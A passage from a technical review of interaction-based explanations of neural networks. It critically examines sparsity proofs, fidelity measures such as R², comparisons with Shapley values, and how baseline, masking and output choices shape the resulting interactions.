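The tolerance also applies to the list before anyone drops the small interactions. A list that matches every output to within ε can have a larger error once the analyst keeps only the interactions above ε, because many small omissions can add up.

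A 2% change in the outputs can cause a much larger change in the interactions. An interaction of k variables adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so changing each output by ε can change the interaction by as much as 2^k × ε. With a 2% tolerance, that is 16% of the mean difference for three variables and about 20 times the mean difference for all ten. This makes the tolerance useful, because it lets the search remove high-order interactions that come from slight irregularities in the outputs. But it also leaves the high-order interactions largely undetermined, even when the outputs match to within 2%.

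### A proof of sparsity under three assumptions

None of this explains why a short list should exist. Ren and colleagues set out to prove that it does for networks that respond to masking in certain ways. They write u(S) for v(S) − v(∅), and ū(m) for the average of u(S) over all masked versions with exactly m variables present. They make three assumptions:

- *No very high orders*: interactions among more than M variables are zero, for some M smaller than n.
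- *Monotonicity*: ū(m) does not fall as m rises, so the network is on average at least as confident when it has more of the input.
- *Gradual decline*: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p × ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p. If p is 1, masking half the variables leaves at least half of the average output. If p is 2, it leaves at least a quarter.

They defend the assumption about high orders by pointing out that masking any one of 100 variables would switch off an AND interaction among all 100. They regard such a complex pattern as a sign of overfitting, which networks don't commonly learn. They also found that high-order interactions were usually close to zero in three language models.

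The proof works with the order sums A(k), where A(k) adds up all interactions of order k, positive and negative. A random selection of m variables out of n includes any given set of k variables with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so the matching theorem gives

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] × A(k), summed over k from 1 to M.

Monotonicity and gradual decline keep the average ū(m) between 0 and m^p × ū(1). Since these averages are weighted sums of the order sums A(k), the bounds also limit the A(k). Ren and colleagues express this limit as growth of the order of n^(p+δ), where the correction δ itself depends on the A(k).

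But an order sum is not a count. An effect of +5 and another of −5 add up to zero, and both may be salient. To deal with this, the proof uses a cancellation ratio η(k), the absolute value of A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the interactions of order k. It equals 1 when all those interactions have the same sign and approaches 0 when they cancel. The number of interactions of order k above a threshold τ is then at most

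|A(k)| / (τ × η(k)).

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. They gave three language models the opening words of a passage and took the log odds of the next word as the output. In each passage they chose ten meaningful words as the input variables and left the other words in place.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that satisfy monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
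| Salient interactions, monotonic inputs | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions, other inputs | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Theoretical bound on the number | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The counts are averages out of 1,024 possible AND interactions, after the 4% adjustment to the outputs. These low averages are the strongest evidence in the paper, but the counts vary considerably between inputs. For OPT-1.3B the standard deviation is 52, well above the mean of 29, so some inputs must have far longer lists than the typical one.

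The monotonicity percentages also need care, because they would probably have been lower if the team had not filtered the inputs. It discarded passages where the model predicted a word like "the", and those where v(N) − v(∅) fell below a cut-off between 1 and 3, depending on the model. On every remaining input, the model was therefore clearly more confident with all ten words than with none, which is part of what monotonicity requires.

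The inputs that violate monotonicity also have short lists, though slightly longer ones. The theorem does not apply to these inputs, so something other than its assumptions must be making their interactions sparse. The same cause may also contribute to sparsity in the other inputs.

### What the bound adds

The bound is less informative than the comparison with the real counts suggests. By the definition of η(k), |A(k)|/η(k) is the sum of the absolute effects of order k. When both quantities are measured on the network, the bound is therefore the total of the absolute effects divided by τ, and in any list of numbers, the number of entries with absolute value above τ is at most that total. For example, if a restaurant bill comes to 100 euros, at most 20 dishes can have cost 5 euros or more. With τ at 5% of the largest effect, a bound of 198 means that the absolute effects total about ten times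 the largest one. That total comes from measuring the interactions and doesn't follow from the three assumptions.

The assumptions must therefore do their work earlier, when they limit the order sums, and the limit they provide can be very loose. Consider a function of ten variables whose output depends only on how many are present. From none to all ten, let the outputs be

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.44, 0.5, 0.56, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.

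The outputs rise steadily. The interaction of all ten variables is zero, so the assumption about high orders holds with M = 9, the value that the team used in its experiments. Gradual decline holds with p of about 1.45, inside the range of 0.9 to 1.5 that the team found for language models. But the interactions are anything but sparse:

| Order | Number of sets | Interaction of each set |
|---|---|---|
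| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 165 | 0 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 252 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 120 | −1.12 |
| 8 | 45 | 1.68 |
| 9 | 10 | −1.68 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

647 of the 1,024 interactions exceed 5% of the largest. The theorem still holds because δ can grow to accommodate the large order sums, but a bound that can grow this way does not guarantee a short list.

The outputs differ from a straight line in only two places, by 0.04 each. If we change 0.44 to 0.4 and 0.56 to 0.6, every variable adds 0.1, and ten interactions describe the function exactly. The 4% adjustment in the 2024 experiments is just large enough to allow these changes. The ten interactions are an excellent description for someone who needs the outputs to within 4%, who would have no use for the 647. So the short list here results from the tolerance, not from the three assumptions, which hold for both versions of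 the function.

### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues build the tolerance into the theory. They drop the assumption about high orders, keep monotonicity, and replace gradual decline with smoothness. If v̄(k) is the average output with k variables present, smoothness requires

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C, so the gain from one more variable cannot change abruptly. The number of interactions larger than ε then has the upper bound

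U = M/(η × ε).

Here M, which earlier stood for a maximum order, is the smallest total that the absolute order sums of the AND and OR interactions together can have while reproducing all the averages v̄(0), …, v̄(n) to within ε. The ratio η still measures cancellation, but now over all orders at once.

To calculate M, an analyst needs only n + 1 averages. For the similar averages in the earlier theorem, Ren and colleagues suggest sampling a modest number of masked versions of each size, which avoids running the network on all 2^n. Zhang and colleagues calculated M for randomly generated sequences of averages that met the two criteria, using 10,000 sequences for each setting of n, C and ε. They report the value that M stayed below in 95% of the sequences. The 95% applies only to these random sequences, and real networks may be distributed quite differently.

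The difficulty is η. Its definition includes the absolute value of every interaction, so an analyst who measures it must already have run the network on all 2^n masked versions and extracted the full list. At that point it is easier to count the salient interactions than to calculate a limit on their number. And if the order sums of the extracted list total M, then M/η is once more the total of the absolute effects, and the bound reduces to the restaurant bill. (They may total more than M, because the extraction minimises a different sum. In that case M/η is smaller than the list's true total, and dividing it by ε need not give a valid limit for that list.)

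The two criteria do not determine η, because they concern only averages. Adding an AND interaction of +1 to half of the 252 sets of five variables and −1 to the other half leaves the order sum A(5), and therefore every average, unchanged. Both criteria still hold, but the function gains 252 strong effects.

In practice, cancellation is moderate. Zhang and colleagues report a mean η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. η is above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs to the language models and more than 86.9% of inputs to the image networks. We can use these values to estimate the bound roughly. Every effect counts on the unmasked input, so M cannot be much less than the difference between v(N) and v(∅). For an input with an average difference and ε at 2% of it, M/ε is at least 49. Dividing by the mean η gives a bound of at least 130 for language models and 198 for image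 networks. For an input with an η of 0.1, the bound is at least 490.

The actual numbers are lower. Zhang and colleagues found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions, depending on the model, out of 2,048 for the image and language networks and 1,024 for the point-cloud network. They saw no marked change in sparsity across language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These counts support the claim of sparsity more directly than the bound does. If η were about as large in new networks as in those already measured, M could be used to quickly forecast how many salient interactions to expect. The forecast would then depend on an observed regularity about cancellation as well as on the two criteria.

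Later restatements tend to omit this qualification. In their paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues write that the number of salient AND interactions grows like n^ξ/τ, with ξ between 1.9 and 2.2. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* gives n^p, with p between 1.5 and 2. Neither formula contains η, without which the number could be far higher.

### Functions with no short list

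Ren and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity fails in some cases. One is parity, where the output switches between −1 and +1 with each added variable. Each interaction of order k then has an absolute value of 2^k. With ten variables, the largest is 1,024, although the output is always −1 or +1, and 386 interactions exceed 5% of that maximum. Parity violates monotonicity, since adding a variable is as likely to lower the output as to raise it.

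Ren and colleagues also trained a small network to judge whether ten-digit binary sequences contained an odd or even number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training examples, and the constant p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. A network can therefore fit the training examples for such a task perfectly even though its outputs drop sharply when inputs are masked. They conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than from the architecture or sparse parameters, and that it appears when the task requires the network to respond smoothly to partly hidden inputs.

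Periodic outputs cause a similar problem. Suppose the output is the sine of an angle, and each variable present adds 60 degrees to the angle. Interactions whose order is a multiple of three are zero, and all others have an absolute value of 0.87. With ten variables, 683 interactions are equally strong, so the list has no sensible cutoff.

Random noise in the outputs is a more practical concern, because it can affect any network. The variance it adds to an interaction doubles with each variable in the interaction, so even slight noise can produce many spurious high-order effects. The team gives this as its reason for adjusting the outputs before counting interactions. The adjustment also removes small but real irregularities in the network's behaviour, because it can't distinguish them from noise.

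### Networks before training

The evidence suggests that untrained networks lack this sparsity. They would have it if it were a by-product of the formula or of the search. According to *Revisiting Generalization Power*, the interactions of a network with random parameters follow a Gaussian distribution, and their total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets of that size. The typical interaction is therefore about equally strong at every order.

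If the 1,023 interactions were random draws from a single bell curve, the largest would usually be a little over three standard deviations from zero. With a threshold of 5% of that, almost 900 of the interactions would be salient, compared with the 29 to 51 that Ren and colleagues counted in trained language models. This estimate doesn't include any search for a good split or any tolerance, both of which would shorten the list somewhat.

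Even an untrained network tends to give related outputs for masked versions of an input that differ by one variable. If each masked output were independent noise, the variance of the interactions would double with each order, and for ten variables their total strength would peak at order six instead of five.

Training removes most of these random interactions, but similar ones can return. *Revisiting Generalization Power* compares the interactions in trained image networks before and after adding random noise to the networks' parameters. The new interactions were concentrated in the middle orders, as in an untrained network, and became stronger as the noise increased. Slight changes to the input images, designed to mislead the network, had the same effect, as did training the network until it began to overfit.

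These experiments measure the total strength of the interactions at each order, but not how many interactions contribute to it. Ren and colleagues also rescale the strengths at each stage of training, because the outputs grow as the network learns. A more direct test of sparsity would extract interactions from the same network before and after training, using the same relative tolerance, and count how many are needed to match the outputs equally well.

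## How closely short lists match real networks

When Zhang and colleagues tested lists of the 100 strongest interactions in August 2026, the sums accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in the networks' outputs. This close fit is an average over all the masked versions, and the unmasked input that people want explained is only one of them.

### The 100 strongest interactions

The team studied four image networks, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies objects represented as sets of points. It extracted interactions from 1,000 photographs, 100 sentences and 100 motorbike shapes. Each photograph or sentence had ten variables, which gives 1,024 masked versions, and each motorbike had nine, which gives 512.

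The score is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ (v − ĥ)² / Σ (v − v̄)²,

where ĥ is the short list's prediction, v̄ is the network's average output over the masked versions of the same input, and both sums run over all masked versions of all inputs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting each input's average every time scores 0. Across the models, R² was 0.997 ± 0.002.

The prediction includes a bias term, a constant that the team adds to all the sums for an input so that the errors average zero. This helps most with dropped OR interactions. An OR interaction of five variables counts in 31 of every 32 masked versions, so leaving it out shifts nearly all the predictions by the same amount, which a constant can offset. The bias term adds only one number per input, but calculating it requires the outputs on all the masked versions.

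This fit, unlike the exact match of the full list, is evidence about the networks. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, even the 100 largest terms of the Fourier form would typically account for only about 43% of their variation.

But the list the team scored was fairly long, given that none of these networks averaged as many as 80 salient interactions. A list of only the salient ones will generally be less accurate.

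### Where the remaining error can fall

A score of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of the squared variation unexplained. If the errors are about equal everywhere, each is about 5.5% of the outputs' standard deviation, which measures how much the outputs vary from one masked version to another. If nearly all the error falls on one of the 1,024 versions, the error there is

√(0.003 × 1,024) ≈ 1.75 standard deviations,

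and the other predictions are practically exact.

That one version could be the unmasked input. With a standard deviation of 2 units of log odds, the list would then be wrong by 3.5 units on the input it is meant to explain. An error that large is enough to predict a probability of 50% where the network gives 97%. This is only possible given the score, and Zhang and colleagues don't report any such case.

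However, the error is likely to be larger than usual on the unmasked input. Suppose the dropped interactions are all AND interactions, equally strong and random in sign. All of them contribute to the output when nothing is masked, but on average only about one in 18 contributes in a masked version. After the bias correction, the typical error on the unmasked input is then a little over four times the typical error overall, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Many users could accept an error of that size, but they would not expect it from a score of 0.997.

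The score can hide a poor fit on a whole input, as well as on a single masked version, because the formula pools all the inputs before dividing. If the outputs for 100 sentences vary equally under masking, and one sentence has an R² of 0.70 while the other 99 fit perfectly, the pooled score is still 0.997. Inputs whose outputs barely change under masking affect the score even less.

Zhang and colleagues also plot the prediction for each masked version against the network's output, which shows large errors better than an average does. Two other papers from 2026 present errors in a similar way. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Junpeng Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, including Quanshi Zhang, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues a language model's training on example answers. The researchers checked four combinations of model and data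 set, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, on emotion labels, legal questions and general instructions. For each masked version, they divided the error by the difference between the network's outputs on the whole input and on the fully masked input. They describe the histograms of these values as highly concentrated around zero.

The significance of a narrow histogram depends on which list the team tested. The team's search may change each output by at most 1% of the same difference, so the complete list's error cannot exceed that limit. A narrow histogram for that list would only confirm that the program works. The published procedure then discards interactions below a threshold. A narrow histogram for the remaining list would be a real finding, because the 1% limit no longer applies.

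In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the strongest 3% or 5% of the interactions, plotted their sums against the outputs on all masked versions, and described the error as minimal. Even 3% can be a long list. Their example question, about which animal does not lay eggs, has nine words and four one-word options. Treating all 13 as variables gives 16,384 AND and OR interactions, so the top 3% is about 490. The 100 interactions in the August test are also about 5% of the total for ten variables. Each additional variable doubles the total, so a fixed percentage soon gives a list too long to read.

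In describing these tests, none of the three papers gives a number for the short list's largest error or for its error on the unmasked input. The teams could easily have calculated both from outputs they already had.

### Scores based on the unmasked input alone

An earlier measure has the opposite limitation. In 2023, Jie Ren and colleagues scored their short lists by the "ratio of the explained causal effects",

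R = Σ |I(S)| / (Σ |I(S)| + |Δ|),

where the sums run over the interactions they kept, and Δ is the network's output on the whole input minus the sum of those interactions. The other masked versions play no part in it. They reported the ratio for three correct predictions, each by a different network. The last column below is not theirs.

| Input | Network's output | Ratio R | Smallest possible error |
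|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence (CoLA data set) | 5.94 | 99.12% | 0.05 |
| Positive sentence (SST-2 data set) | 15.97 | 95.80% | 0.67 |
| Handwritten 4 (MNIST data set) | 9.01 | 98.11% | 0.17 |

A short list can have a ratio near 100% and still predict the network's output badly. Suppose an analyst keeps two interactions, +10 and −10, and the network's output is 1. The short list predicts 0, so its error is as large as the output itself. The absolute effects add up to 20, so the ratio is 20/(20 + 1), or 95.2%, close to the published figure for SST-2. With +100 and −100, the prediction would still be 0, but the ratio would be 99.5%.

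The ratio does give a lower limit on the error. The kept effects and Δ add up to the network's output, so their absolute values total at least the absolute value of the output, and |Δ| must be at least (1 − R) times the output's absolute value. The last column of the table gives this limit. An upper limit requires the total of the absolute effects, which may be much larger than the output if positive and negative effects cancel.

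The team chose its lists by a better criterion than the ratio. It removed interactions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal left the smallest total squared gap over all masked versions. The final gap would have been more informative than the ratio. The team also used the ratio to compare networks, and found that those trained on deliberately misleading inputs needed fewer interactions to reach a given ratio. Cancellation raises the ratio, so lists with equal ratios may differ in accuracy, and some of the difference between networks could come from the measure.

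The fine-tuning study by Junpeng Zhang and colleagues has another test that uses only the unmasked input. They added up the interactions that survived fine-tuning, converted the sum into a probability for the target word, and calculated the usual training loss, which is lower when that probability is higher. The surviving interactions gave a lower loss than those that fine-tuning removed or that appeared late in the process, so they support the target word more. But a low loss doesn't show that a list closely matches the network, because a list that gave the target word a higher probability than the network does would have a lower loss than one that matched the network exactly.

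### The comparison with Shapley values

On the 2023 paper's measure of unfaithfulness, the average squared gap over the masked versions, interactions beat every other method by more than ten orders of magnitude. These are some of the results for a five-layer network on three data sets:

| Method | TV news | Census income | Bike sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 125.5 | 55.6 | 11,000 |
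| Shapley Taylor index, up to pairs | 182.0 | 34.7 | 7,685 |
| Shapley Taylor index, up to triples | 177.7 | 41.0 | 10,000 |
| Harsanyi interactions | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The bottom row uses the full list, so its error comes only from rounding. The Shapley values in the top row are not designed to predict masked outputs. The TV news network has ten Shapley values, compared with 1,024 interactions, so they could reproduce all 1,024 outputs only by luck.

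The scoring rule puts Shapley values at a further disadvantage. It adds up only the scores of the variables present, with no constant term to correct the predictions, so the prediction for the fully masked input is always 0, whatever the network outputs there. In the earlier film example, the Shapley values (−3 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film") have an average squared gap of 2 over the eight masked versions. Adding 1 to every prediction halves it, and the 2026 test allows the short list of interactions this kind of correction.

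The middle rows suggest that keeping more information does not by itself improve the score. The Shapley Taylor index up to triples includes more numbers than the one up to pairs, but it does worse on two of the three data sets. The index has to account for the whole output, so it assigns the effects of larger groups to the largest groups it allows. With triples, it counts part of an effect that needs five variables as soon as three of them are present. This is sensible for dividing credit, but it makes the index poor at predicting masked outputs.

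The figures are also hard to interpret by themselves, because they are in squared units of each network's output. Unlike R², the measure does not divide them by the outputs' variation. The bottom row is for the full list of interactions, so the table doesn't show how a list short enough to read would compare with ten Shapley values.

### Lists of equal length

Kang and colleagues made the fairer comparison in 2024. They plotted R² against the number of terms in the explanation for three models: a breast-cancer classifier, a language model that judged film reviews, and another that answered multiple-choice questions. Inputs had about 20 variables, so the full list had about a million AND interactions. For all three models, a few thousand of them, less than 1% of the list, brought R² close to 1. This supports the claim of sparsity, but a few thousand interactions are still far too many to read.

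For the cancer classifier and the film reviews, lists of interactions had up to twice the R² of Shapley values, or the closely related Banzhaf values, with the same number of terms. For the multiple-choice questions, interactions did little better than the best scores for single variables, probably because the variables were sentences and one sentence usually contained the whole answer.

Interactions may have outperformed Shapley values partly because Kang and colleagues adjusted the sizes of the selected interactions to improve the fit but used the largest Shapley values unchanged. The comparison with Faith-Banzhaf scores, which are the single-variable scores with the highest possible R², is more convincing. Kang and colleagues gave these scores the same adjustment, and interactions still did better on the first two tasks. Jie Ren and colleagues had decided against such adjustments because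 adjusted numbers are no longer Harsanyi interactions and lose their meaning in game theory. An analyst therefore has to choose between the most accurate short list and one whose numbers keep their original definition.

### Predicting masked versions nobody has run

The August 2026 test scored the 100 interactions on the same outputs the team had used to calculate them. This is harmless as long as the claim concerns those outputs, although it is usually a serious flaw in machine learning. An input with ten variables has 1,024 masked versions, and the team ran them all.

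With 1,000 variables, nobody can run all the masked versions, so an analyst has to calculate interactions from a sample of outputs and predict the others. The universal matching property doesn't help with the prediction, because the full list has one interaction for every output, and any value for a missing output is compatible with some full list. The analyst can predict the missing outputs only by assuming that most interactions are zero.

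Even then, the sample has to include the right masked versions. Suppose we know every output in the film example except the one for "not good" without "film". Two equally short lists of AND interactions match the other seven. Both give −1 to "not" and 3 to "good", but one gives −4 to the pair "not good" and the other gives −4 to the full phrase "not good film". The first list correctly predicts −2 for the missing output, while the second predicts 2. Telling them apart requires a test on the masked version left out of the sample.

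The sparse Möbius transform, an algorithm that Kang and colleagues proposed in 2024, works from such a sample. It chooses masked versions in which different interactions are unlikely to get mixed up, identifies the interactions that stand alone, and subtracts them to expose others. On artificial functions with 1,000 variables and 100 randomly placed interactions, it recovered every interaction exactly from about 100,000 of the roughly 10³⁰¹ masked versions, and therefore predicted all the outputs it had not seen. But these functions were designed to satisfy the algorithm's assumptions.

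Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the earlier algorithm fails on real networks because the AND form amplifies noise. Their method instead looks for a few large Fourier terms, since small errors in the outputs stay small in that form. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy channels, to choose which words to mask. For 1,000 variables, this takes about 38,000 runs of the network.

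Researchers tested SPEX on film reviews, questions about Wikipedia articles, and questions that require counting or arithmetic. For each input, they measured R² on 10,000 randomly masked versions. On short inputs, SPEX was about as accurate as the best methods that examine every interaction up to a size limit. Those methods become too slow as inputs grow, so on long inputs of up to about 1,000 variables, SPEX could be compared only with methods that score each variable separately. It reconstructed the outputs up to 20% better than they did.

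*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer runs of the network because it first fits a simpler model to the network's outputs. It uses more masked versions for fitting when the input is longer. For 100 words, the experiments used between about 1,300 and 5,300, and measured R² on 1,000 test versions per input. As the number of fitting versions increased, a Lasso model soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This suggests that the networks' outputs depend on combinations of variables that a simpler list can't capture, however much data is used to fit it. SPEX needed more runs of the network to match ProxySPEX's R², so ProxySPEX was about three times as fast overall on a small language model and about five times as fast on a larger model for images and text.

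These results, from a different research group, support the idea that a few terms can predict a network's response to masking. However, SPEX finds its short lists in the Fourier form. It can convert its predictions into AND interactions afterwards, but the conversion amplifies errors in the same way as before, so individual AND interactions can be inaccurate even when R² on unseen masked versions is high.

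Random test versions of long inputs also tend to be heavily masked. If each of 1,000 words has an even chance of being masked, nearly all the test versions keep between 450 and 550 words. A sample of 10,000 versions almost certainly won't include the original text or a lightly masked version of it, so a list could do very well on this test and poorly on the text as written.

A second test in the *SPEX* paper uses inputs closer to the original text. Kang and colleagues masked the few variables that each method predicted would change the output most, then measured the actual change. On long inputs, SPEX found variables with larger effects than the single-variable methods did. This is useful for learning which words matter, but the test counts any large change as a success, even if the method predicted a change of a very different size.

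## Choices of mask, input variables and output

Before calculating interactions, an analyst must choose which parts of the input to treat as variables, what to replace masked variables with, and which network output to explain. These choices determine the 2^n outputs, one for each way of masking the n variables, that the interactions are calculated from. The matching theorem guarantees that the interactions match these outputs exactly whatever the analyst chose, so an exact match is not evidence that the choices were sensible.

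Other explanation methods depend on similar choices. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies 26 of them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. The Harsanyi formula settles only the last. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that choosing v is the most important step, because the axioms researchers cite to justify a formula govern only how it combines the values of v. Their argument is about Shapley values, but the seven axioms for Harsanyi interactions have the same limitation.

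### What replaces a masked variable

Suppose the output is v = z1 × z2 and the input is z1 = 2, z2 = 3. Here are the interactions for two choices of baseline values.

| Variables kept | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Interaction | Output, baseline (1, 1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| z2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

With baselines of 0, the whole output comes from one interaction of 6. With baselines of 1, the output is the sum of a constant of 1, individual effects of 1 and 2, and an interaction of 2. Each set of effects exactly matches the four outputs computed with its baselines.

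For baselines b1 and b2, the interaction is (2 − b1) × (3 − b2), which can be any number. Baselines of −1 make it 12, twice the output. If the baselines are 2 and 3, masking changes nothing, so every interaction is zero and the list contains only the constant 6. This list is as short as possible and matches perfectly, but it explains nothing. Similarly, masking a black patch in a brain scan with a black baseline changes nothing, so the patch can't have any effect, even if the network relies on it being dark.

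Ren, Li and colleagues chose baselines by searching for values that make the interactions sparser. Their search minimises the squared gaps between the interactions' sums and the network's outputs, plus a penalty on the absolute effects. The gaps are zero for every baseline, so only the penalty can change. For that reason, they call this the safest way to shorten the list of interactions, but the zero gaps also mean that matching can't rule out bad baselines. A separate rule therefore limits the search, which starts from each variable's mean in the data and may move only a small distance from it, set at 1% of the variable's variance.

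In 20 samples from the television news data, the learned baselines usually produced fewer salient interactions than the mean baselines did. The team acknowledges that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network. A low count of salient interactions may therefore partly result from how the baseline was learned.

### Is there a correct baseline?

The group's reason for preferring baselines that give short lists comes from Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They consider a function with a single pattern,

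f = w × (x1 − 2) × (x2 − 3),

at the input x1 = 3, x2 = 4, where the output is w. Setting x1 to 2 or x2 to 3 switches the pattern off, so these are the natural baselines, and they give one interaction of w. With baselines of 1, the formula returns a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w and −3w, and an interaction of 6w. These also add up to w. More generally, Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that wrong baselines for m of a pattern's variables can split it into as many as 2^m interactions. They conclude, citing Occam's razor, that the best baselines are those that leave the fewest salient interactions.

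This is persuasive for functions that have a correct baseline, but not every function has one. In z1 × z2 + (z1 − 1) × z3, the first product disappears when z1 is 0 and the second when z1 is 1, so no single value of z1 represents its absence in both. A large network presumably uses the same input in many ways, and nothing guarantees that one value switches them all off.

The tests on artificial functions do not address this problem. They show that the search works well when true baselines exist. It found the right value about 98% of the time for 100 generated functions with known baselines, and 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the settings, for a set of functions from earlier research. The true values were 0 or 1, and an answer counted as right if it was within 0.5 of the true value. For real images, Ren, Zhou and colleagues accept that people usually cannot determine the true baselines.

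They therefore tested baselines for real images indirectly. They masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs and added up the absolute values of the interactions in the masked images. They then subtracted the total for white noise and divided the result by the total for the original images. A good baseline should give a low ratio, because it removes existing patterns without creating new ones.

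| Baseline | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the unmasked parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With zero baselines, the digits had more interaction strength after masking than before. Mean baselines did much better on the digits but worst of all on the photographs, so neither common default is always safe. The learned baselines did best on both, but they had an advantage because the team trained them to reduce quantities closely related to those in the ratio.

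The team also compared explanations of a network that predicts income. In the explanations that used learned baselines, occupation mattered more than marital status, which the team called "somewhat consistent with our life experience". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this agreement is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. The network may well rely on marital status more than people expect, in which case a faithful explanation would look wrong to them.

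### Which number counts as the output

Suppose a network's log odds for a category are 2x1 + 2x2, where each variable is 1 when present and 0 when masked. The table expresses the network's predictions as log odds, probabilities and odds (the probability of the category divided by the probability of everything else).

| Variables present | Log odds | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
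| one | 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| both | 4 | 0.98 | 54.6 |
| Interaction of the pair | 0 | −0.28 | 40.8 |

The two variables appear to act independently when the output is measured in log odds, to partly duplicate each other when it is measured in probability, and to strongly reinforce each other when it is measured in odds. Each description is correct for its own scale. Log odds are a reasonable default because they have no upper limit, whereas a probability of 0.88 leaves little room for a second piece of evidence to raise it. But variables that don't interact on the log-odds scale may not have independent effects on the probability, which may be what a user cares about.

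Zhang and colleagues allow the analyst to explain either the log odds or the logit, the raw score that a network gives a category before converting scores to probabilities. These two outputs can also have different interactions, because adding the same amount to every category's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If two image patches raise every logit by 5 only when both are present, the logit has an interaction of 5 between them and the log odds have none. A strong interaction in a logit may therefore have no effect on the prediction.

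For language models, the analyst also has to choose a target word. If masking a phrase makes the model write "battery" instead of "assault", the log odds of "assault" fall sharply, although the two words may mean nearly the same in context. When an answer takes several tokens (words or word pieces), *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) adds up their log odds. This also adds up each interaction's effects on the tokens, so effects of +3 on one token and −3 on the next sum to zero and do not show up in the list of interactions.

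### Parts of the input that stay in place

Computing the full list for an image with 25 regions would require more than 33 million runs of the network. In experiments published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by masking only some of the regions. For their image networks, they worked on a feature map, a grid of numbers that the early layers compute from the image. They trimmed its edges, divided the rest into a 5 × 5 grid of blocks, and used the ten blocks with the highest average activation as the variables. To mask a block, they replaced all its values with a fixed baseline vector that has one number for each channel of the map. They never masked the other 15 blocks.

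The version with "everything masked" therefore keeps 60% of the blocks, and these fixed blocks also affect the interactions. In the earlier film example, "good" had an effect of 3 and the pair "not good" had an effect of −4. If we leave "not" in place and treat only "good" and "film" as variables, "good" has an effect of −1 and no words interact. The list of effects still matches all four outputs, but it no longer includes the negation, and "good" looks like a negative word.

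In general, an AND interaction calculated with a fixed context is a sum of interactions from the full list:

I_fixed(S) = Σ I(S ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of the fixed parts.

In the film example, this is 3 − 4 = −1. With 15 fixed blocks, each reported AND interaction is the sum of 32,768 interactions from the full list. A reported pair may depend on as many as 17 blocks, so a finding that most interactions are low-order applies only to the ten chosen blocks while the others stay visible. Any OR interaction that includes a fixed block, by contrast, is always triggered, so it becomes part of the constant.

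Zhang and colleagues used one set of variables to count salient interactions and another to check whether image networks meet the two criteria in their theory of sparsity. For the check, they merged the 25 blocks into 12 pairs and one single block, which gives 13 variables and 8,192 masked versions, with no block permanently in place. This is a sensible way to cover the whole grid, but the count used ten variables and a fixed context, so a network that meets the criteria in one set-up need not meet them in the other. The check would support the explanation of sparsity more directly if it used the same variables as the count.

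### Feature maps that no image produces

Masking a feature map avoids drawing black squares on a photograph, but the masked map may be one that no photograph could produce. VGG-16, one of the networks, takes a standard image with about 150,000 colour values, while the map being masked has about 1.6 million numbers. The early layers compute all of these numbers from the same pixels, so the numbers constrain one another, and images can produce only a small part of the possible maps. Neighbouring positions in the map also depend on overlapping groups of pixels, so replacing one block and leaving its neighbours intact can easily break these constraints.

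When the mask is applied to features inside the network, the masked versions are altered internal states that no picture shown to the network could produce. The interactions then describe how the later layers respond to these states. They don't describe how the early layers would respond to an image with an object removed, although a reader might naturally take "masking the dog's ear" to mean that.

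### Grouping words into phrases

For language models, Zhang and colleagues choose meaningful words and phrases by hand and mask each one by replacing the embeddings of all its tokens with a baseline embedding. Grouping tokens keeps the list short, but it changes the order of the interactions. If "take it easy" in the opening example is treated as one variable, its third-order interaction of 2.0 becomes a first-order interaction of 2.4, which includes the smaller effects inside the phrase.

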